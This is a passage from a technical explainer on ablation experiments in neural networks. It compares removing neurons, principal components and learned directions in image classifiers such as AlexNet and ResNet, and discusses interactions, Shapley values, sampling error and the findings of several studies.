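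Removing either neuron leaves a sum of s, which still has the right sign. Removing both leaves 0 for every picture, so the classifier is right half the time. Each neuron has a variance of 1 and their covariance is also 1, so the first principal component is the diagonal, with a variance of 2, and the second has a variance of 0.

| Order of removal | None removed | One removed | Two removed |
|---|---|---|---|
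| Neurons, either first | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Principal components, highest variance first | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Principal components, lowest variance first | 100% | 100% | 50% |

As in the two-neuron dog classifier, removing either neuron alone doesn't lower accuracy because the remaining one is enough, but removing both lowers it by 50 percentage points. The interaction is the joint loss minus the sum of the individual losses. Here, the interaction is 50 − (0 + 0) = +50 points.

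An interaction can also be negative. *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory* (Amjad, Liu and Geiger, 2018) gives the example of two on-off neurons with an "exclusive or" rule, where the picture belongs to the first class when exactly one neuron is on. If all four combinations are equally common, fixing either neuron at "off" makes half the labels wrong. Fixing both does no further harm, so the joint loss is 50 points, although the individual losses sum to 100.

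The duplicate neurons interact only because the measure is accuracy. The sum starts 2 away from zero on the correct side, and removing each neuron brings it 1 closer to zero. Accuracy doesn't change after the first removal because it depends only on the sum's sign. A continuous measure, such as the loss or the margin (the correct class's score minus the highest other score), would show the effect of each neuron. It would also break ties, which are common when ranking thousands of neurons by accuracy.

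Other interactions arise inside the network, and a continuous measure does not eliminate them. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied the attention heads that GPT-2-small uses to identify which of two people received something. Three heads are mainly responsible for writing the correct name to the output. Removing all three changed the correct name's lead over the other name, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensated. Removing the backup heads as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

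Gong and colleagues proved that a completely dormant backup can be impossible to distinguish from an irrelevant part using any measurement of individual parts of the intact network. They therefore measure each head's effect twice, with the three main heads present and with them removed, and rank heads by how much the effect grows. This ranking placed a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94.1% of the time. The best ranking based on the intact network alone did so 66.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

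A greedy search also re-measures after each removal, which helps more in finding the least harmful removals than the most harmful ones. Suppose the layer with the duplicate neurons also has a third neuron that the later layer doesn't use. Removing any one of the three alone leaves accuracy unchanged. A greedy search for the least harmful removals may start with one of the duplicates, but removing the other would then lower accuracy by 50 points, so the search removes the unused neuron next. Accuracy stays at 100% until the last removal. A greedy search for the most harmful removals may remove the unused neuron first, because it considers only one removal at a time and all three neurons have the same individual effect in the intact network.

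### Averaging over many combinations

Another way to deal with interactions is to average a neuron's effect over many differently damaged networks. Ghorbani and Zou average the fall in accuracy when a filter is removed over random removal orders, so that the filter is sometimes removed early and sometimes late. This average is the Shapley value, which game theory uses to divide a group's winnings among its members. Removing one of the duplicate neurons lowers accuracy by 50 points in the half of the orders where it comes second and has no effect in the other half, so its Shapley value is 25 points. The falls along any single order add up to the total fall, so the Shapley values do too.

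The 20 filters chosen in Inception-v3 had the highest Shapley values. Removing the top 10 reduced accuracy to 38%, and removing the top 30 reduced it to the level of random guessing. Ghorbani and Zou also ranked filters by their importance to individual classes, such as zebras. Overall, ranking filters by Shapley value was more effective for finding critical filters than ranking them by their individual effects.

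In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) used Shapley values to rank the 200 hidden-layer neurons in networks that recognise handwritten digits. They trained some networks with regularisation (a penalty on large weights) and some without. Removing the 40 highest-ranked neurons reduced the regularised networks to guessing but left the others at 50% accuracy. Removing the other 160 neurons instead did not affect the regularised networks and slightly harmed the unregularised ones. Even with the same architecture, task and ranking method, the accuracy curve depends on how the network was trained.

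Component attribution replaces random orders with random subsets. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, estimate the contribution of every filter to the network's output on one image as follows:

1. Set a random 5% or 10% of the filters to zero and record the margin for that image.
2. Repeat this with many other random subsets.
3. Fit a linear regression that predicts the margin from a constant plus one score for each filter still in place.

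A filter's score estimates how much the margin would fall if that filter were removed while a random few per cent of the others were also missing. Averaging each filter's scores over many images gives a ranking for the whole test set. The method requires only parts that an experimenter can switch off in any combination, so it would also work for principal components.

Shah and colleagues used 100,000 subsets for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, which has 22,720 filters. They then removed new random subsets of 5% of the filters and compared the predicted margins with the real ones. The correlation was 0.65 for the regression scores and 0.34 for the sum of individual effects. In a vision transformer the gap was smaller, with correlations of 0.76 for the regression scores and 0.65 for the sum. Individual effects therefore partly predict the effect of removing components together, though how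 well they do so varies between networks.

The regression assumes that the contributions add up, which is only approximately true. It still predicted the effects of somewhat larger removals quite well. In a smaller network, Shah and colleagues fitted it with 10% of filters removed, and the correlation fell only from 0.74 to 0.68 when they removed 15%. However, a cumulative curve continues to 100%, so scores fitted at 5% or 10% are a better guide to its beginning than to its end.

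Larger subsets can suit other networks. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) removes 75% of the attention heads at once, because removing them individually suggested that no single head was responsible for passing on information from the image. Removing more than 50% of the heads gave a ranking in which fewer heads accounted for the model's behaviour, and the exact share above that level made little difference.

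### Ranking neurons by information

Amjad and colleagues ranked neurons without removing any. They ran a set of validation images through small fully connected networks, recorded whether each neuron was on (above zero, in networks with ReLUs) for each image, and computed three quantities:

- Entropy measures how unpredictable the neuron's state is. It is highest, at one bit, for a neuron that is on for half of the images.
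- Mutual information is the entropy minus the unpredictability that remains once the class is known. A neuron that switches on and off for reasons unrelated to the class has none.
- Kullback–Leibler selectivity compares how often the neuron is on for one class with how often it is on overall, and takes the class with the largest difference.

They then removed neurons in each order and measured accuracy on separate test images. When they ranked all the neurons of a network together, removing those with the least mutual information with the class did more damage than removing neurons at random. Within a single layer, removing those with the most mutual information usually did more damage. Neurons in the first layer tend to have little mutual information individually, but the later layers depend on them. Neurons in the second layer have more, but many duplicate one another. Removing the lowest-ranked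 neurons across the whole network therefore removes the first layer almost before anything else. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship within groups reverses when the groups are combined.

The relationship within layers was clear in ReLU networks but weaker in networks with batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, or with a smoother activation function. Anyone who ranks neurons by a measure should first check that the measure's typical values are similar across layers, or work on one layer at a time, as the AlexNet study did.

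Information about the class is different from importance to the network, as the duplicate and exclusive-or neurons illustrate.

| Measure, for each neuron | Duplicate neurons | Exclusive-or neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Individual effect on accuracy | 0 points | 50 points |
| Shapley value | 25 points | 25 points |
| Mutual information with the class | 1 bit | 0 bits |

Each pair of neurons completely determines the class, but the duplicates look irrelevant when ranked by individual effect, and the exclusive-or neurons look irrelevant when ranked by mutual information. Shapley values give credit to all four neurons but can't distinguish the duplicate pair from the exclusive-or pair.

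### Reducing a curve to one number

With the same replacement value, all the curves for a layer start and end at the same accuracy, whatever the basis or order of removal. The average fall per removal is therefore the same for every curve, and two curves can differ only in how early accuracy falls.

The area under the curve summarises how early accuracy falls, and a smaller area means an earlier fall. To compare layers of different sizes, the experimenter plots accuracy against the fraction removed, from 0 to 1, and joins the points with straight lines. For the duplicate neurons, the area is 87.5% when the experimenter removes neurons one by one and 62.5% when the experimenter removes principal components in order of variance. Morcos and colleagues used a normalised area to compare hundreds of networks.

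The area under the accuracy curve is a poor summary when accuracy collapses near the start. In a layer of 4,096 neurons, a sudden collapse after 42 removals and one after 84 give areas that differ by only about 1% of the starting accuracy. The number of neurons removed before accuracy halves distinguishes the two easily, but it ignores the rest of the curve. Accuracy can also rise again after a removal, so the experimenter should state whether the number refers to the first time accuracy falls below half. With two classes, half of a perfect score is no better than guessing, so a better threshold is halfway between the intact network's accuracy and the accuracy of guessing.

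### The cost of measuring

Ordering removals by variance or at random requires no accuracy measurements, so the only ones needed are those for the points on the curve. Measuring accuracy after 1, 2, 4, 8 removals and so on takes 13 measurements for a layer of 4,096 neurons, plus one for the intact network.

Measuring individual effects takes more computation. Removing each of 4,096 neurons alone and testing on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images takes about 205 million passes through the network. A removal doesn't affect earlier layers, so the experimenter can run each image up to the chosen layer once, cache the activations, and repeat only the later layers. For AlexNet's first fully connected layer, the cached activations take up about 0.8 gigabytes, and only the last two layers have to be rerun for each neuron.

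A complete greedy search of the same layer would need 4,096 + 4,095 + … + 1, or about 8.4 million, accuracy measurements. Using all 50,000 images for each measurement would take about 420 billion partial passes. Stopping after a few dozen removals or using fewer images makes the search feasible.

Ameen and Vadera (2026), in *Loss-Aware Feature-Map Pruning in Convolutional Neural Networks Using Multi-Armed Bandits*, save work by testing some channels more than others. A multi-armed bandit is a gambler's problem: which of several slot machines to play when each pays out at an unknown rate. Here each channel is a machine. A trial removes one channel, measures the change in loss on a small batch of images and puts the channel back, with a high reward if the removal did no harm. One of their two methods always tries the channel with the highest value of

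average reward so far + √(2 log t / n),

where t is the number of trials so far and n is the number given to that channel. The second term favours channels that have had few trials.

Testing the removal of each of K channels on all N images, in batches of B, takes K × N/B batch evaluations. That is about two million for 4,096 neurons, 50,000 images and batches of 100. The bandit search saves time if it needs far fewer trials. On a small network for handwritten digits, its rewards agreed strongly with the exhaustive measurements. But the search concentrates on channels that are safe to prune, and its estimates for the damaging ones are rougher. Reversing the reward would concentrate the search on the damaging channels, which better suits an experimenter who wants to know what accuracy depends on.

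### Sampling error

With a constant replacement value, repeating a removal on the same images gives exactly the same accuracy, but accuracy can differ on another sample of the same kind of images. The standard error from this sampling is √(p(1 − p)/n) for accuracy p on n images. For AlexNet, with an accuracy of roughly 56%, the standard error on 50,000 images is about 0.22 percentage points.

That figure overstates the uncertainty in a change in accuracy, because the intact and damaged networks classify the same images and agree on most of them. Only images that switch between correct and wrong affect the change. Suppose removing a neuron makes 200 correct labels wrong and 150 wrong labels correct. The net loss is 50 images, or 0.10 points, with a standard error of about √(200 + 150) ≈ 19 images, or just under 0.04 points. Treating the two accuracies as independent would give a standard error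 of 0.31 points, which is too large to detect the loss.

A loss of 2.7 standard errors would be fairly strong evidence if the experimenter had tested only one neuron. Among 4,096 neurons with no real effect, about 15 would show a loss at least that large by chance.

Testing on more images does not reduce the variation between random orders or between separately trained copies of a network. Amjad and colleagues averaged their curves over 35 or 50 networks trained from different random starting weights. Dey and colleagues used a pretrained AlexNet, and the sampling error from the test images does not measure how much the curves would change with retraining.

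### Ranking and measuring on different images

Ranking neurons by individual effect and then drawing the curve on the same images exaggerates the early fall in accuracy. The top neurons rank high partly because they matter and partly because chance inflated their measured effect on those images. If none of 4,096 neurons had any real effect and each measurement had an independent error of 0.04 points, removing the top neuron would still appear to lower accuracy by around 0.14 points, although the expected drop on new images would be zero.

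The solution is to rank on one set of images and measure accuracy on another. Ghorbani and Zou split ImageNet's validation set into two halves of 25,000 images, then computed Shapley values on one and tested on the other. At 56% accuracy, halving the test set raises the standard error from 0.22 to 0.31 percentage points. Swapping the halves and averaging the two curves recovers much of the lost precision.

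The split matters even more for a greedy search, which picks the worst-looking neuron again at every step. Random orders don't have this problem, and variance orders largely avoid it because computing them doesn't use the labels.

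## Results when single neurons are removed

Removing one neuron from a large image classifier usually lowers its overall accuracy by less than one percentage point, but it can lower accuracy on a single class by 20 points or more. Two papers from 2018 emphasized different parts of this result and seemed to disagree about whether individual neurons are worth studying.

### Random removals and memorised labels

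Morcos and colleagues asked why some networks classify new images better than others. A network can classify all its training images correctly by learning what the members of each class have in common, or by memorising the label of every image. They expected a network that memorises to use more of its neurons, so that removing a random one would be more likely to lower its accuracy.

To force networks to memorise, they shuffled the labels of some training images. They trained a fully connected network on MNIST (handwritten digits), an 11-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, and the 50-layer ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Then they removed neurons in ten random orders, from every layer of the MNIST network and from the last three layers of the other two. They measured accuracy on the training images, because a network can't predict a shuffled label from a new image. For ImageNet they used top-5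 accuracy.

All the networks started near 100% accuracy. As neurons were removed, accuracy fell faster in the networks trained on shuffled labels, although a larger share of shuffled labels did not always mean a faster drop.

Networks trained on correct labels showed a similar pattern. Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks with the same architecture on CIFAR-10, varying only the starting weights, the order of the images and the learning rate (the size of each training step). The five networks with the fewest errors on new images lost less accuracy when neurons were removed than the five with the most errors. In a separate experiment, they trained 192 networks, two for each of 96 training settings. The rank correlation between the area under a network's curve and its test accuracy was 0.914, where 1 means both measures put the networks in the same order. They also repeatedly drew 48 of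 the settings at random. The setting with the largest area was the best of the 48 in 13% of the draws and among the best five in 83%.

This correlation compares whole networks, so it doesn't show which neurons matter in any of them. It also comes from one small dataset, and differences in network width can distort the comparison. *Frivolous Units* measured how many random units an experimenter can remove before 20% of a network's predicted labels change. Doubling the width of ImageNet networks multiplied this number by 3.2 to 3.9. Networks trained on random labels also gained removable units as they grew wider, so accuracy can fall slowly because a network has spare neurons, even if it has learned nothing general.

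Training methods also affect how quickly accuracy falls as neurons are removed. Morcos and colleagues trained MNIST networks with dropout rates of 10%, 20% or 30%. These networks lost little accuracy until about that fraction of their neurons had been removed. Beyond that point, accuracy fell much faster in the networks trained on shuffled labels. This is probably because a network can protect memorised information against dropout by storing copies of it, but training rewards only as many copies as the dropout rate requires. Batch normalisation made the CIFAR-10 networks more robust to neuron removal.

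Morcos and colleagues removed only neurons, although their paper's title refers to "single directions". To test other directions, they added random noise to every neuron at once, which moves each point in activation space in a random direction. The memorising networks were again more sensitive. But noise leaves some of the original information in place, so this was a weaker test than removing random directions would have been.

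### Selective neurons and overall accuracy

Morcos and colleagues then tested whether the neurons that respond mainly to one class are the ones the network depends on most. They measured each neuron's class selectivity as

(μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂),

where μ₁ is the neuron's average activation for the class that excites it most and μ₂ is its average over all the other classes. A neuron that averages 9 for zebras and 1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.8. A neuron that is active for only one class has a selectivity of 1.

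The rank correlation between a neuron's selectivity and the rise in test loss when it was removed was 0.095 on MNIST, so selectivity was almost useless for predicting importance. On CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so removing more selective neurons tended to do less damage. Most of that negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. Pooling the layers may also have strengthened it (Simpson's paradox), since neurons in early layers were less selective and did more damage when removed. On ImageNet, removing selective channels did no more harm than removing unselective ones. Ranking neurons by mutual information with the class, instead of selectivity, gave similar results.

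Morcos and colleagues concluded that methods that explain a network through its highly selective neurons "may be misleading". They also suggested that selectivity might harm performance, which later studies tested by training networks to have less selective neurons.

### Losses in single classes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues replied a few months later in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. They trained AlexNet and ResNet18 on ImageNet and on Places, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. After removing each neuron, they measured the accuracy on each class as well as the overall accuracy.

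One neuron in the last convolutional layer of the Places AlexNet responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points for youth hostels and by 15 points for bedrooms. Removing a neuron that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. Removing any single neuron from the three convolutional layers plotted changed overall accuracy by less than one point, but for more than half the neurons in the last convolutional layer, removal lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

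These losses barely change the overall accuracy because it is an average over 365 classes. A loss of 23 points in one class lowers the average by 23/365, or 0.06 points. Removing the bed neuron lowers the average by 0.2 points, which is a net loss of about 73 points summed over all classes. Youth hostels and bedrooms account for roughly half of that.

Zhou and colleagues also ran a greedy search for each class. Averaged over all classes, removing five neurons from the last convolutional layer lowered a class's accuracy by about 28 points, and removing ten, about 4% of the layer, lowered it by over 40. Removing random neurons made almost no difference. They don't mention using a separate set of images to choose the neurons, so the figures are probably somewhat too high, but selection bias is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

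Both papers found that removing more selective neurons tended to reduce overall accuracy less. Zhou and colleagues also looked at the most damaged class and found that removing more selective neurons reduced its accuracy more.

An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose that, in a network with 1,000 classes, removing neuron S reduces accuracy on one class to zero and leaves the others unchanged, while removing neuron G lowers accuracy on every class by one percentage point. Overall accuracy then falls by at most 0.1 points without S and by 1 point without G. G is therefore at least ten times as important as S when measured by overall accuracy, but S can be up to 100 times as important as G when measured by the largest loss in any class.

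This explanation works less well for MNIST and CIFAR-10, which have only ten classes. If removing a neuron ruins accuracy on one of ten classes, overall accuracy falls by up to 10 percentage points, which should be easy to see. Zhou and colleagues did not test those datasets, so their results don't fully explain the weak correlation on MNIST.

Meyes and colleagues removed individual neurons from a very small MNIST network, with 20 neurons in its first hidden layer and 10 in its second. The intact network had an accuracy of 94.6%. Removing one neuron from the first layer lowered overall accuracy by 44.5 points, and accuracy on each of the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9 by more than 80 points. Removing another lowered overall accuracy by 11.6 points, mostly because accuracy on the digit 1 fell. The second neuron's role is easier to describe, but overall accuracy depends on it much less. These effects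 are large partly because the network has so few neurons, yet four of the 20 in the first layer hardly mattered.

Removing some neurons raised accuracy on a particular class. For example, removing one neuron from the same layer lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points but raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.7 points. Meyes and colleagues suggest that training had reduced accuracy on 5s in exchange for higher accuracy on the other digits.

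They also trained 20 more copies of the network and compared how unevenly the loss of accuracy on each digit was spread over the neurons. Accuracy on the digits 1 and 4 tended to depend heavily on a few neurons, while accuracy on the digit 2 depended more evenly on many. The pattern varied from copy to copy, so a map of what each neuron contributes in one trained network may not apply to another with the same architecture.

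Selectivity is a more consistent guide to which class depends most on a neuron. Zhou and colleagues trained five copies of AlexNet on Places and fitted a simple classifier to the neurons of three of them. The classifier used a neuron's selectivity for each class to predict which class's accuracy would fall most when the neuron was removed. On the other two copies, it picked the correct class out of 365 for 38% of neurons.

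### Neurons compared with random directions

The class losses might have nothing to do with neurons in particular. If removing any direction from the layer ruined some class or other, the bed neuron would be an unremarkable example. Zhou and colleagues tested this by rotating the axes of activation space at random. They

1. multiplied each activation vector by a random rotation, giving a new set of coordinates that each mix all the neurons;
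2. set one of the new coordinates to zero;
3. applied the inverse rotation and passed the result to the next layer.

The second step replaces the activation along a random direction with zero. Without it, the inverse rotation would restore the original activations and leave the network unchanged. A layer of 256 neurons gives 256 random directions, all at right angles to each other.

For each neuron and each random direction they removed, Zhou and colleagues recorded the drop in accuracy for the most damaged class, then sorted these drops from largest to smallest. In both the last convolutional layer of AlexNet and the last group of layers in ResNet18, the drops were larger for neurons than for random directions. Removing neurons also had a larger effect on overall accuracy, but they had to magnify the scale of the graph to make that gap visible.

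There is a mathematical reason to expect this pattern. Let a be the activation vector and let g be the gradient of the loss, which lists how fast the loss changes as each activation changes. Removing a direction v by zero replacement subtracts the position v·a along v, so for a small removal

change in loss ≈ −(v·a)(v·g).

Adding this up over all the directions in a basis gives −a·g. Rotating the axes doesn't change a·g, so the average effect of a removal on the loss is about the same in any basis. The basis can only change how unevenly the effects are spread. If the network recognises waterfalls mostly through a few neurons, removing one of them does a lot of damage to that class. Each random direction contains only a little of every neuron, so removing one does a little damage to many classes. The approximation doesn't account for large removals or the jumps in top-1 accuracy, so it is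 compatible with the small gap that Zhou and colleagues measured.

The control shows that removing a neuron does more damage in these two networks than removing a random direction. But random directions are a weak comparison, because in a layer of 256 neurons, the squared overlap between a random direction and any particular direction of interest averages only 1/256. Removing a direction chosen to fit the activations, such as a principal component, might still do more damage than removing any neuron, and the experiment did not test such directions.

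### How large a class loss can arise by chance

The largest accuracy loss across many classes is biased upwards, because taking the maximum tends to select a class whose measured loss was inflated by chance. ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so each image accounts for 2 percentage points of its class's accuracy.

If removing a neuron turns 1% of all images from right to wrong and another 1% from wrong to right, regardless of class, overall accuracy does not change. With 50 images per class, the average class loses half an image and gains half an image. But among 1,000 classes, the largest net loss will typically be four images, or 8 percentage points. A reader who saw only that loss might wrongly conclude that the neuron specialised in that class.

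Places has 200 validation images per class, so each image counts for half a percentage point of a class's accuracy. On Places, the largest class loss for the same neuron would typically be about 3 points. The losses of 23 points for youth hostels and 50 points for waterfalls correspond to 46 and 100 images, far more than chance would produce. The bias also affects the random directions in the rotation control, so it can't explain the gap between neurons and random directions unless removing a neuron changes many more labels than removing a random direction.

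Finding the most damaged class on half of the images and measuring its accuracy loss on the other half gives a fairer estimate. But on ImageNet, each image then accounts for 4 percentage points of a class's accuracy, so only large losses will be distinguishable from noise.

### Groups of filters

Removing several neurons together can greatly lower overall accuracy, but the effect depends on the layer and on how the experimenter chooses the neurons. Meyes and colleagues studied VGG-19, an ImageNet classifier with 16 convolutional layers. For each filter in a layer, they removed that filter together with the filters whose weights were most similar to its own. Each removed group contained from 1% to 25% of the layer's filters.

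Removing larger groups of filters reduced accuracy more on average, but some layers mattered much more than others. With 10% of a layer's filters removed, top-1 accuracy fell furthest for the 11th and 15th convolutional layers (numbered 33 and 46 in the software). In the 13th layer, removing 25% of the filters reduced accuracy barely more than removing 10%. The order of importance also varied by class, and accuracy on some classes improved after a removal. The fall in accuracy from removing filters in one layer is therefore a poor guide to the effect of removing the same number in another.

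Meyes and colleagues then retrained only the layers after the damage. After they removed 25% of the filters in either of the two most important layers, one pass through the training images brought top-5 accuracy back to within one percentage point of its original value. After repeated rounds of removal and retraining, only about 20% of the filters remained, and accuracy still recovered to within 4 points. The trained network had depended on the removed filters, but the remaining ones carried enough information for the later layers to learn to do the task nearly as well without them.

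Ghorbani and Zou found the 20 filters whose removal left Inception-v3 with 8% accuracy by searching the whole network, not just one layer. The most important filters for overall accuracy tended to be in early layers, where they respond to simple properties such as light against dark or vertical stripes against smooth surfaces. Every class depends on such properties, so removing these filters can affect all the later layers.

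To find filters that mattered for one class, Ghorbani and Zou first set aside the 20% that contributed most to overall accuracy, then ranked the rest by their Shapley values for the class. They reported results for carousels, zebras, police vans and dumbbells. Removing 40 filters sharply reduced the network's ability to recognise the chosen class and left overall accuracy intact. For carousels, removing 20 cut accuracy to 8%. Filters that mattered for one class were more common in deep layers. One of the important filters for dumbbells responds to people with visible arms, probably because photographs of dumbbells often include someone lifting them.

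Inception-v3 therefore contains both kinds of neuron from the invented example. A few are general filters that all classes need, while others are more specialised and matter to only a few classes. Most neurons hardly affect overall accuracy when removed alone, but removing a well-chosen set of 10 or 20 affects it noticeably.

### Recent experiments on larger networks

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 mostly remove groups of neurons, often chosen by their measured influence on the output. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a channel's activation from its contribution, which is how much the channel raises or lowers the network's highest class score. A very active channel can have a contribution near zero, or a negative one if its activity is evidence against the class.

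One study estimated the contributions of ResNet-50's channels for all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and used a sparse autoencoder to find groups of channels that tend to contribute together. It then removed the channels with the largest weights in the groups most closely associated with the class "black widow". Removing 2% of the channels greatly reduced accuracy on black widows and left the other classes largely unaffected. Keeping only the selected channels left a network that could recognise black widows and little else.

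Across the 1,000 ImageNet classes, eliminating the network's accuracy on a class also generally took fewer removals when channels were chosen by contribution than when they were chosen by activation. The method worked less well on ViT-B, a vision transformer. Melander and colleagues drew their test images from the set they had used to find the groups, so the size of the effect on new images is less certain.

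#### Neurons chosen for each image

Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Granular Concept Circuits*, chose a different set of neurons for every image. They started from neurons whose activation for that image was in the top 1% of their activations over all images. For each of these, they looked for neurons in the next layer whose activation fell unusually far when the earlier neuron was set to zero, and which shared with it many of the images that activate them most. They repeated this layer by layer to get a set of connected neurons, which they call a circuit.

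They then set all the neurons in an image's circuits to zero, and compared the result with that of zeroing the same number of random neurons. The table gives the accuracy of three transformers on ImageNet, in per cent. Swin-T processes an image in local windows, and CLIP-ViT is trained to match images with captions.

| Model | Intact | Random neurons removed | Circuits removed |
|---|---|---|---|
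| ViT | 76.61 | 77.19 | 58.47 |
| Swin-T | 81.92 | 81.34 | 36.92 |
| CLIP-ViT | 62.19 | 59.75 | 23.78 |
| Average | 73.57 | 72.76 | 39.72 |

On average, removing the circuits lowered accuracy by 33.85 points, and removing random neurons lowered it by 0.81. The drop from removing circuits ranged from 18 points for ViT to 45 for Swin-T. Part of the gap between circuits and random neurons may come from the amount of activity removed. The circuits start from neurons that are unusually active for the image, while most neurons in a random set are probably not, so a control with equally active neurons would be a fairer comparison.

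For convolutional networks, Kwon and colleagues reported class scores instead of accuracy. In ResNet-50, removing the circuits lowered the average score from 17.17 to 6.41, and removing random neurons lowered it to 15.66. These figures do not measure how many predicted labels changed, since a network predicts the same label if all its class scores fall by the same amount.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers*, removed far fewer neurons, only one from each layer. Their method scores a set of neurons by raising them together from zero to their actual activations and adding up how strongly the probability of the correct class responds along the way. It goes through the layers in order and picks the neuron in each layer that gives the highest score. They compared this method with picking the most active neuron in each layer. The table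 gives the change in ImageNet accuracy, in percentage points, after setting the selected neurons to zero.

| Model | Neurons removed per image | Most active | Most influential |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | 12 of 36,864 | +0.07 | −2.40 |
| ViT-B-32 | 12 of 36,864 | −0.15 | −3.81 |
| ViT-L-32 | 24 of 98,304 | +0.16 | −5.28 |
| MAE-B-16 | 12 of 36,864 | −2.80 | −26.50 |

Removing the most active neurons had almost no effect on the three ViT models, which agrees with Melander and colleagues' finding that a neuron's activation is a poor guide to its influence. MAE-B-16 has nearly the same architecture as ViT-B-16, but it was first trained to fill in hidden parts of images, and it lost eleven times as much accuracy. How much a network depends on a few neurons can therefore vary greatly with its training.

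The influence measure lost nearly all its advantage over activation when Wang and colleagues kept only five neurons per layer, chosen separately for each class, and set all others of the same type to zero. Accuracy was 54.1% when they chose the five by influence and 53.2% by activation. They tested each image with the neurons chosen for its own class, so the selection itself provided information about the correct answer.

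Wang and colleagues also used the correct label to choose which neurons to remove, because they were looking for neurons that support the correct class. When they doubled the selected neurons' activations instead, accuracy rose by 2 to 7 points, which is less surprising given that the label had guided the choice. Kwon and colleagues did not use the label, but they too chose new neurons for every image. The accuracies in both tables therefore come from a differently damaged network for each image, so they are not comparable with a point on a cumulative curve, where the same neurons are missing for every image.

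## Results when principal components and learned directions are removed

Zhou and colleagues found that removing a neuron lowers accuracy more than removing a random direction. But unlike random directions, principal components and learned directions are fit to the layer's activations. In most layers of AlexNet, removing the highest-variance principal components lowers accuracy more than removing the highest-variance neurons. The results for learned directions are less consistent.

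### Principal components of AlexNet

For each layer of AlexNet, Dey and colleagues plotted four curves of top-1 accuracy on ImageNet's validation images, removing either principal components or neurons, in either descending or ascending order of variance. They reasoned that accuracy should fall fastest when they removed the directions the network depends on most.

In most layers, but not all, removing the highest-variance principal components lowered accuracy more than removing the highest-variance neurons. Dey and colleagues conclude that explanations of networks like AlexNet should use a basis such as principal components rather than neurons. The exceptions are a reason not to apply that advice to every layer. The exceptions also show that the accuracy result was not certain in advance, unlike the explained-variance result.

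In the first fully connected layer, 42 principal components (1% of the total) explain 80% of the variance, but it takes 2,782 neurons (68% of the total) to explain as much. On average, each of those components explains about 390 times as much variance as each of the other 4,054, while each of those neurons explains less than twice as much as each of the other 1,314.

Ranking by variance therefore separates the components of this layer sharply but barely distinguishes one neuron from another. Removing neurons ranked in some other way, for example by Shapley value, might lower accuracy more. The AlexNet curves compare only rankings by variance, so they don't show whether this could lower accuracy as much as removing the same number of components. Removing 42 components also removes far more of the layer's activity than removing 42 neurons, which may explain part of the difference.

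Dey and colleagues compared accuracy curves under ablation only for AlexNet. They also published an interactive display of the principal components of ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16.

They call principal component analysis far from the ideal decomposition, because it gives a linear view of activations that lie on curved surfaces. For example, the curve detectors in InceptionV1 become active one after another as a curved line rotates, and after a full turn the activations return to their starting values, so the points form a closed loop. A single straight direction can't follow a loop, so describing the line's orientation takes at least two components, none of which represents orientation by itself.

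Principal components can also miss properties that other directions capture. In 2020, Dey and colleagues listed seven properties they expected to find in each of InceptionV1's first two layers, such as the angle of stripes and the contrast between green and red. Using 16 directions each, independent component analysis found all seven in both layers, while principal component analysis found five in the first layer and six in the second, missing the contrast between green and red both times. As with the artificial filters, they judged success by looking at generated images.

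The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes principal component analysis as fast and stable. In benchmark tests on language models, it did worse than most alternatives, including sparse autoencoders, at detecting concepts and at steering (changing a model's output by altering its activity along a direction). But it did better than sparse autoencoders in some tests of locating where a model carries out a task.

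### Keeping a few directions

When components are removed in order from lowest variance to highest, the last part of the curve shows how accurate the network is with only its top components left. Other researchers have measured this directly by choosing a few directions to keep and removing the rest.

*SVCCA* (2017) introduced a method for choosing them that compares two networks. It has two steps:

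1. Singular value decomposition, which is closely related to principal component analysis, finds the directions of greatest variance in a layer of each network.
2. Canonical correlation analysis then looks for pairs of directions, one from each network, along which the activations rise and fall together as closely as possible.

The most active neurons of the two networks looked very different, but the leading pairs of directions were almost identical apart from their signs. Trained networks also performed equally well without further training when the experimenters kept far fewer directions than the layer had neurons, as long as they chose the directions with this method.

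*On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports a similar test with ordinary principal components, keeping just enough to preserve 95% of the variance. That took 16 of 512 components for ResNet18, 14 for ResNet34 and 15 for DenseNet121, another convolutional network. ResNet18's accuracy fell from 86.84% to 86.80%, and the accuracy of the other two changed about as little.

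The small number of components is less surprising if the task had few classes. When a network's last layer computes one weighted sum of its inputs per class, the predicted label depends only on the differences between these sums. With ten classes, nine differences determine the rest, so at most nine directions in the previous layer can affect the label, however many neurons it has. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the limit is 999. The task was probably easier than ImageNet, because accuracies of 86% to 88% are well above the top-1 accuracy that these networks normally reach on it. The results are therefore a poor guide to how many directions an ImageNet classifier needs.

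The paper also concludes that most of the other dimensions are uninformative noise, but the experiment doesn't show this. If a layer carried the same information twice, keeping either copy alone would preserve accuracy. This kind of test can show that the kept directions are enough for the task, but the discarded ones may still contain information about it.

Engineers can use the same approach to make networks smaller. *Change-of-Basis Pruning via Rotational Invariance* (2025) rotates a layer's activations onto principal components before pruning, which concentrates most of the activity in a few axes. The method skips centring because it measures an axis's importance by the sum of squared activations along it, and uncentred components make that sum as large as possible for the top axes.

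### How components and neurons develop in training

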